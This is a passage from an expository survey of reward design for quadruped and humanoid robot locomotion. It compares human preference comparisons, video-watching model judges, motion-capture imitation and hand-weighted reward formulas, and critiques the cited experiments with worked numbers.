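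In a second study, five people each described two behaviours of their own choosing and ranked four suggestions for each. They rated the results 5.5 out of 7 on average. Random suggestions with rankings scored 4.0, and GPT-4's settings without rankings scored 3.9. When participants could ask GPT-4 in words for changes, the score rose only to 4.2. Clark and colleagues point out that most people don't know the difference between a pace and a trot, so they find it easier to rank gaits than to describe what they want. The sample is very small, but the finding fits the basic argument for using comparisons.

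### Judges that watch video

Vision-language models process images as well as text, which should make them better suited to judging style. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, October 2026) used one as a critic. A language model writes a reward program, and reinforcement learning trains a policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro then views the robot from several angles and describes how its movement differs from the request, for example that it drags its hind legs when asked to trot. The criticism goes into a record of all earlier attempts, which the language model uses to choose which reward to revise next.

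The video criticism appears to help. On three gaits, removing the record of earlier attempts cut the average accuracy of the movement from 51 to 11 per cent, and removing the video criticism as well cut it to 2 per cent. Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test removing only the video criticism, so the experiment doesn't show how much it adds when the record is available. People preferred ROOT's gaits to those of other methods in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on the gait, and 51 per cent is practically an even split.

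The same paper gives a reason not to use vision-language models as the only judges. Three other models rated each finished movement from 1 to 5, using videos and facts from the simulator. They gave 3.94 to a trot trained with LAPP and 4.17 to a pace, although the trot's accuracy was 0 per cent and the pace's was 7 per cent. They gave 4.61 to another method's trot, which had an accuracy of 10 per cent, and 4.67 to ROOT's, which had 87 per cent. Low accuracy doesn't always mean that the legs were out of step, because the measure multiplies survival, speed tracking, coordination and smoothness, so a near-zero value for any of them makes the result low. Even so, a judge that rates the last two trots almost equally would be a poor source of reward.

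Sadikoglu and colleagues also removed LAPP's environment reward, as *MAPL* had. This version did well on two other gaits. It reached 71 per cent accuracy on a canter, level with ROOT, and was the most accurate method on a spider-like crawl. LAPP's comparisons can therefore teach some movements on their own, despite its failure in *MAPL*.

Vision-language models can judge a task more easily when success is visible at the end. In *RoboReward* (2026), a model trained for robotics scored a physical robot arm's attempts, and the arm's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10 to 80 per cent. A trot is harder to judge because the model has to follow four feet over time, whereas a single picture shows whether a drawer is open.

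Several of these methods have produced policies that work on physical quadrupeds. Clark and colleagues ran theirs on a small robot called Pupper, and Jian and colleagues got a real Go2 to trot, bound and climb stairs with 17 cm steps. Policies trained for the same length of time with Eureka or the hand-written reward often fell on the stairs, although Jian and colleagues don't report how many times. LAPP learned stairs faster in simulation, so its advantage on the real robot may reflect faster training more than a better final policy.

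Sadikoglu and colleagues took more detailed measurements of a trotting Go2, with seven or eight trials for each of three controllers. ROOT's policy stepped more regularly than both the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward, but the manufacturer's controller kept the diagonal legs more closely in step. They also measured joint speeds, but caution that these don't establish energy efficiency.

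## When do recorded motion or hand-written rewards work better?

People can't supply a walking robot's torques, but reinforcement learning finds them whatever the source of the reward. The reward can come from people's comparisons of clips, from a measure of how closely the robot follows a recorded movement, or from a formula written by an engineer. Comparisons are hard to replace only when nobody can demonstrate the movement or measure its success.

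### Copying a movement without its torques

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded cartwheels, kicks and flips. The recordings gave only the pose at each moment. The policy had to find suitable target joint angles 30 times a second, and a proportional–derivative controller turned them into torques.

Peng, Coumans and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals*, then taught a real quadruped, the twelve-joint Laikago, to move like a dog. Their procedure has five steps:

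1. A motion-capture system records the dog, including the positions of its hips and feet.
2. A program converts each frame into a pose for the robot's body, which roboticists call retargeting.
3. A formula rewards the simulated robot for following those poses closely.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward, while the simulator varies the robot's physical properties from run to run.
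5. A short search on the real robot adjusts the policy to the hardware.

Retargeting deals with the correspondence problem. For each frame, the program looks for the joint angles with the lowest cost:

cost = (sum of squared distances between the dog's hips and feet and the robot's) + (penalty for unusual joint angles)

Suppose the dog stands on straight legs 60 cm long, and the robot's legs reach only 50 cm. Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting pose puts the hips 5 cm too low and the feet 5 cm too high. The robot in this reference therefore hovers above the ground, which no torques can achieve. The policy can only approximate this motion, so the reward has to tolerate small errors. The reward is the sum of five terms, each equal to its weight when the match is perfect. The last column is calculated from the published formulas, with the error spread evenly over the joints or feet.

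| What should match the reference | Weight | Error that halves the term |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.5 | 6 degrees at every joint |
| Joint speeds | 0.05 | 0.76 radians per second at every joint |
| Foot positions relative to the body | 0.2 | 6.6 cm at every foot |
| Position and orientation of the body | 0.15 | 19 cm, if the orientation is right |
| Velocity and rotation of the body | 0.1 | 0.59 metres per second, if the rotation is right |

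A robot that stands on the ground, with its body 5 cm below the hovering reference, loses only 0.007 of a possible 1 point per step. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct the mistake in the reference with almost no loss of reward.

Someone had to choose these weights, but Peng and colleagues could use the same formula for different gaits, hops and turns. Recorded motion also gives the policy far more guidance than a judge could. One second of retargeted movement contains 30 poses of twelve joint angles each, or 360 target values, while a choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information.

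A recording can also supply starting poses for practice. In 2018, Peng and colleagues found that learning spins and flips depended on starting runs from poses along the recording and ending failed runs early. A character learning a backflip starts some runs in mid-air, so it can practise the landing before it has learned to take off. Comparisons can't supply these poses, because judges can only choose among movements the robot has already made.

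However, the tracking formula has no torque term, so a steady torque and a rapidly alternating one earn the same reward if they produce the same movement. Peng and colleagues reduced this problem in the 2020 system by smoothing the target angles before the robot applied them.

### Movements that nobody can perform

Imitation doesn't require a recording, so it may still be an option for a movement that no person or animal can demonstrate, such as a backflip on one leg. The *DeepMimic* method also works with keyframed motion, in which an animator sets a series of poses by hand. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (2023) describes a real quadruped that runs, jumps and backflips after training on a mixture of animal recordings and manually designed movements.

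Drawn motions weaken the case for comparisons more than recordings of dogs do, because a designer can draw a movement without having a body that could perform it. But the designer needs skill to decide how high the body rises, how fast it turns and when the leg folds. If a drawn flip needs more push than the motors can give, it may be too far from any possible movement to be useful. A judge can prefer one flip to another without knowing any of this.

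### Learning a style from a few seconds of movement

Tracking a recording also requires the robot to match the recording's timing and speed. If the dog walked at 0.8 metres per second and an operator asks for 1.2, the robot cannot follow both the recording and the command. Adversarial motion priors avoid this conflict by rewarding movement in the style of the recording, without specifying which pose should come next.

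They do this with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell short pieces of recorded movement from short pieces of the robot's. (It has nothing to do with the discriminator in DAPPER, which predicts whether a judge will be able to choose.) Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, train theirs to output 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the robot's. If D is the output for the robot's latest movement, then

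style reward = c × max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

where c sets the strength of the reward. Movement that the discriminator can't distinguish from the recording, with D at 1, earns c. An output of 0 earns 0.75c, and an output of −1 earns nothing. As the robot improves, the discriminator trains on its new movements too, so a trick that earned a high reward yesterday may stop working. The fixed second network in Tien and colleagues' experiment lacked this protection.

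Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a real quadruped this way with a few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. They added the style reward to a task reward, and it replaced the many hand-written terms that engineers normally use to prevent unnatural movement. They also report that the robot moved efficiently and changed gait naturally. The robot was perhaps efficient because dogs move efficiently, but a recording of a dog contains no torques, so imitating it doesn't guarantee efficiency.

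The discriminator that Li and colleagues use receives five consecutive sets of joint angles. If these come from consecutive steps of the policy, which runs 50 times a second, they cover 0.08 seconds. A stride lasts several times as long, so the discriminator can't directly compare one stride with the next and may miss a limp that a viewer would notice.

Humanoids are now the most natural use for human recordings, because their bodies resemble ours. Li and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which humanoids dance by tracking a person's poses in real time. They also trained a Unitree G1 to walk using a public set of retargeted human movements, and to get up from the floor using movements they recorded. Both policies worked on the physical robot. For skills like these, asking people to choose between clips of a flailing humanoid would be a slow way to convey what a few seconds of motion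 capture already contains. Li and colleagues still used hand-written rewards alongside the recordings, because a style of movement doesn't specify how fast the robot should walk or how it should respond to a push.

### Ten terms for a quadruped

*MAPL* lists the ten terms of its expert reward for the simulated Go2. The last column is an assessment of what a person could judge from an ordinary clip.

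| Term | Weight | Could a viewer judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the commanded speed | 1.0 | Only if the screen shows the command |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | Only if the screen shows the command |
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | −2.0 | Large bounces |
| Rolling and pitching speed, squared | −0.05 | Large wobbles |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00001 | No |
| Joint accelerations, squared | −0.00000025 | Only visible shaking |
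| Thigh or calf hits something | −1.0 | Usually |
| Joint goes past its limit | −10 | Rarely |
| Time that the feet spend in the air | 1.0 | Yes |
| Change between consecutive commands, squared | −0.01 | Only visible shaking |

A program can compute every term of a hand-written reward at every step, including the ones that viewers miss. The formula is also easy to inspect. An engineer can see that the robot avoids its joint limits because one violation subtracts 10 points, while perfect speed and turning together add 1.5 per step.

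The weights are harder to justify. The speed term is exp(−error²/0.25), where the error is in metres per second. Suppose all twelve motors alternate between 30 and −10 newton-metres instead of holding a steady 10. The sum of the squared torques rises from 1,200 to 6,000, and the motors produce about five times as much heat. At a weight of 0.00001, this costs an extra 0.048 points per step. A robot that walks 0.11 metres per second too fast or too slow loses the same amount. The formula therefore treats a fivefold increase in heat as no worse than a small error in speed. (The terms for acceleration and for changes in command may add to the cost.)

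*PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) weights torque very differently for the same robot. Its speed term has the same shape, with a weight of 1.5, and its torque weight is 0.0002. When the two objectives count equally, the fivefold increase in heat reduces the reward as much as a speed error of about 0.5 metres per second. Relative to speed, torque counts 13 times as much as in the *MAPL* formula. Neither set of weights is wrong. Engineers seldom have a principled way to weigh heat against speed, so they try some weights, watch the robot and try again.

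The right weights also depend on the robot's body. The penalty is sixteen times as large for a robot that needs four times the torque, so a formula that works on a Go2 may lead a heavier quadruped to move too little. The weights also affect how the robot learns. When Mousa and colleagues trained a policy mainly for efficiency, it took 1,700 to 1,900 training steps to stay up for whole episodes, compared with 600 to 700 for a policy with balanced objectives. They attribute the delay to the reward for low effort, which does little to help a policy find a gait. This makes sense because a robot can save energy by hardly moving.

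A reward term can also have side effects. The reward for time in the air encourages the robot to lift its feet instead of shuffling, but Dowdy and Chagas Vaz suspected that a similar term kept the legs of their B1 in the air too long at low speeds. In Mousa and colleagues' version, each foot earns a reward on landing for time in the air beyond half a second, but only when the robot has been told to move. They also penalise uneven use of the feet, with an extra penalty for any foot that touches the ground less than 5 per cent of the time. Without such a term, a robot might hold one leg up and walk on the other three.

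Engineers can often add a reward term to correct a problem once they have seen it. In the PEBBLE experiments, people's 200 answers stopped Walker from walking on one leg, but a penalty for uneven foot use would probably have worked as well. Comparisons are more useful when nobody has worked out which measurement separates a good walk from a bad one, but once somebody has, a formula is the better choice. However, the list of terms can keep growing. *PALo* (2025) warns that robots can exploit loopholes in overly complex rewards and end up moving unstably or unnaturally, and *MAPL* describes balancing so many terms as tedious and brittle.

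### A backflip from one video

*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) compared three policies trained to make the one-legged Hopper backflip, each with a different source of reward: a hand-coded formula, comparisons between clips (following the 2017 method), and a single video.

For the video method, a person watched 0.3-second clips of the video and the robot side by side and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict the rating from the video frames and the robot's own states and commands, and the predicted rating became the reward. Both methods that used people had 350 annotations, 200 on random movement and 150 while the policy was learning. Each run lasted eight seconds.

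| Source of reward | Human annotations | Highest score on the backflip formula | Backflips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded formula | None | 19,859.81 | 2 |
| One video and similarity ratings | 350 | 3,365.18 | 2 |
| Comparisons between clips | 350 | 2,064.27 | 1 |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the video method performed comparably to the formula and significantly better than comparisons. The number of flips supports the first claim, but the scores don't, since the formula's policy scored almost six times as high. A higher score is expected for that policy because it was trained directly on the formula. The evidence for the advantage over comparisons is one extra flip and a higher maximum score. The table gives no averages or variation between runs, so chance could explain much of that advantage.

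The test also favoured the method that used the video. The video showed an identical Hopper performing the best run of the policy trained on the formula, so somebody had already solved the task. The method was then scored on that same formula. The comparison method had 350 answers, compared with 900 for the 2017 backflip, and its judges had a different goal, as many flips as possible in eight seconds. The experiment shows that an example can make a small number of human answers more effective, but not how the methods would rank with more answers or on a robot with more legs.

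In a second test, closer to a real use, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the demonstration with a six-second YouTube video of a person doing a backflip and collected 365 ratings. Judging by a series of still frames, Hopper learned to flip. The raters implicitly matched the person's two legs and two arms to the robot's single leg when they judged how similar the two movements looked, so nobody had to retarget the motion explicitly.

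The network only roughly reproduced people's ratings. On clips of random movement, it predicted the exact rating only 42 per cent of the time. Most random movements look nothing like a backflip and got a 1, so the network had few examples of the high ratings that matter most later in training. Its training did partly carry over to hopping. With 55 new ratings for hopping, a network already trained on backflips led to a maximum score of 767, compared with 433 for one trained from scratch and 1,007 for a policy trained on a hand-coded reward.

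### Preferences that nobody learned

In three recent papers on "preference-conditioned" locomotion, engineers write a reward for each of several objectives, and the preferences are numbers a user enters to set how much each objective counts. These methods don't involve comparing clips or learning what anyone prefers.

Mousa and colleagues group eight hand-written terms into three objectives:

reward = w_1 × (following commands) + w_2 × (stability) + w_3 × (efficiency) + (fixed terms)

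The weights w_1, w_2 and w_3 add up to 1. At the start of each training run, the program draws them at random and gives them to the policy as an extra input. The policy learns to walk differently for different weights, so the user can change the weights later without retraining. The fixed terms cover what any usable gait needs, such as even use of the feet.

The other two papers concern humanoids. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the user choose between a robot that keeps to its commanded velocity and one that yields when somebody pulls it. Their formula converts the pull into a velocity, so the robot can follow a hand much as it follows a joystick. Li and colleagues' walking policy trades long steps against resistance to pushes. When their robot gets up from the floor, the choice is between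 resisting pushes and saving energy. In simulation, moving from the energy-saving extreme to the push-resistant one raised average energy use from 463 to 666 joules and the share of robots that stayed up under strong pushes from 62 to 97 per cent.

Mousa and colleagues measured the effect of the weights on a real Go2. With the same recorded commands, changing from equal weights to a strong emphasis on efficiency lowered the energy used per metre by 18 per cent, from 124.6 to 102.3 joules, but raised the average position error from 53 to 62 cm. In a faster test, where the commands were not matched as closely, energy use fell by 30 per cent, but the typical speed error grew from 0.44 to 0.74 metres per second. Each figure is an average of five trials, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance. Still, the user reduced energy use, which a viewer can't see, by changing three numbers.

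Such a policy partly solves the problem of weighing effort against appearance. Designers don't have to fix the trade-off before training, because users can try several settings and see what they give up with each one. But users can only choose among the objectives that engineers have written, so they can't use these three weights to request a cheerful walk.

### Choosing by task

Imitation is usually the better choice when the desired movement has been filmed or motion-captured, or when an animator can create it. A humanoid's dance or a dog-like trot requires a particular pose at almost every moment, and the reference motion supplies those poses directly. People may still be useful for checking the result, but there is little reason to have the robot learn the movement from their preferences.

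A hand-written reward works better when a simulator can measure success, as it can for following a speed command, using little energy and staying upright. Engineers who can state a limit but not a sensible weight for a term in the reward can use constraints, as Kadokawa and colleagues did for speed and collisions.

The case for comparisons is strongest when people recognize what they want only when they see or feel it, such as a quadruped that looks "scared" or an exoskeleton stride that feels comfortable to a particular wearer. There may be no recording or agreed measurement of either. Many tasks are partly like this, including the 2017 backflip, for which a hand-written reward produced a flip but not an elegant one.

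For these mixed tasks, it makes sense to build a working gait from hand-written rewards or recorded motion and use comparisons to adjust its style. The judges then see robots that already walk, and the policy is less likely to drift into movements that the reward model can't score. Jian and colleagues' LAPP takes this approach, with a language model as the judge.

Mousa and colleagues offer indirect evidence against letting judges change the basic gait. Their robot fell in 6 per cent of difficult runs when the gait-producing terms stayed fixed, and in up to 21.8 per cent under alternative designs, such as one that let the user weight those terms too. Their users set weights instead of answering questions, but a reward learned from comparisons could cause similar falls if it were strong enough to override the terms that keep the robot upright.

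A simpler combination would use comparisons to set the user's weights. If three objectives share a total weight of 1 in steps of 0.1, and each gets at least 0.1, there are only 36 possible combinations. Six perfectly informative comparisons could in principle identify the user's choice, and each would only require running the same trained policy twice with different weights. People would need to see the energy used in each run, though, or they would choose on looks alone.

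Combining comparisons with recorded motion is harder, because the two can conflict. Suppose a robot learns to trot from recordings of a dog, and people then prefer clips in which the robot lands more softly than the dog did. The learned reward is higher for the softer landing, but the discriminator scores it lower because it differs from the recordings. Designers could lower c, but the trot might then lose other qualities. They could also add the preferred clips to the recordings, so that the discriminator learns to accept the softer landing.
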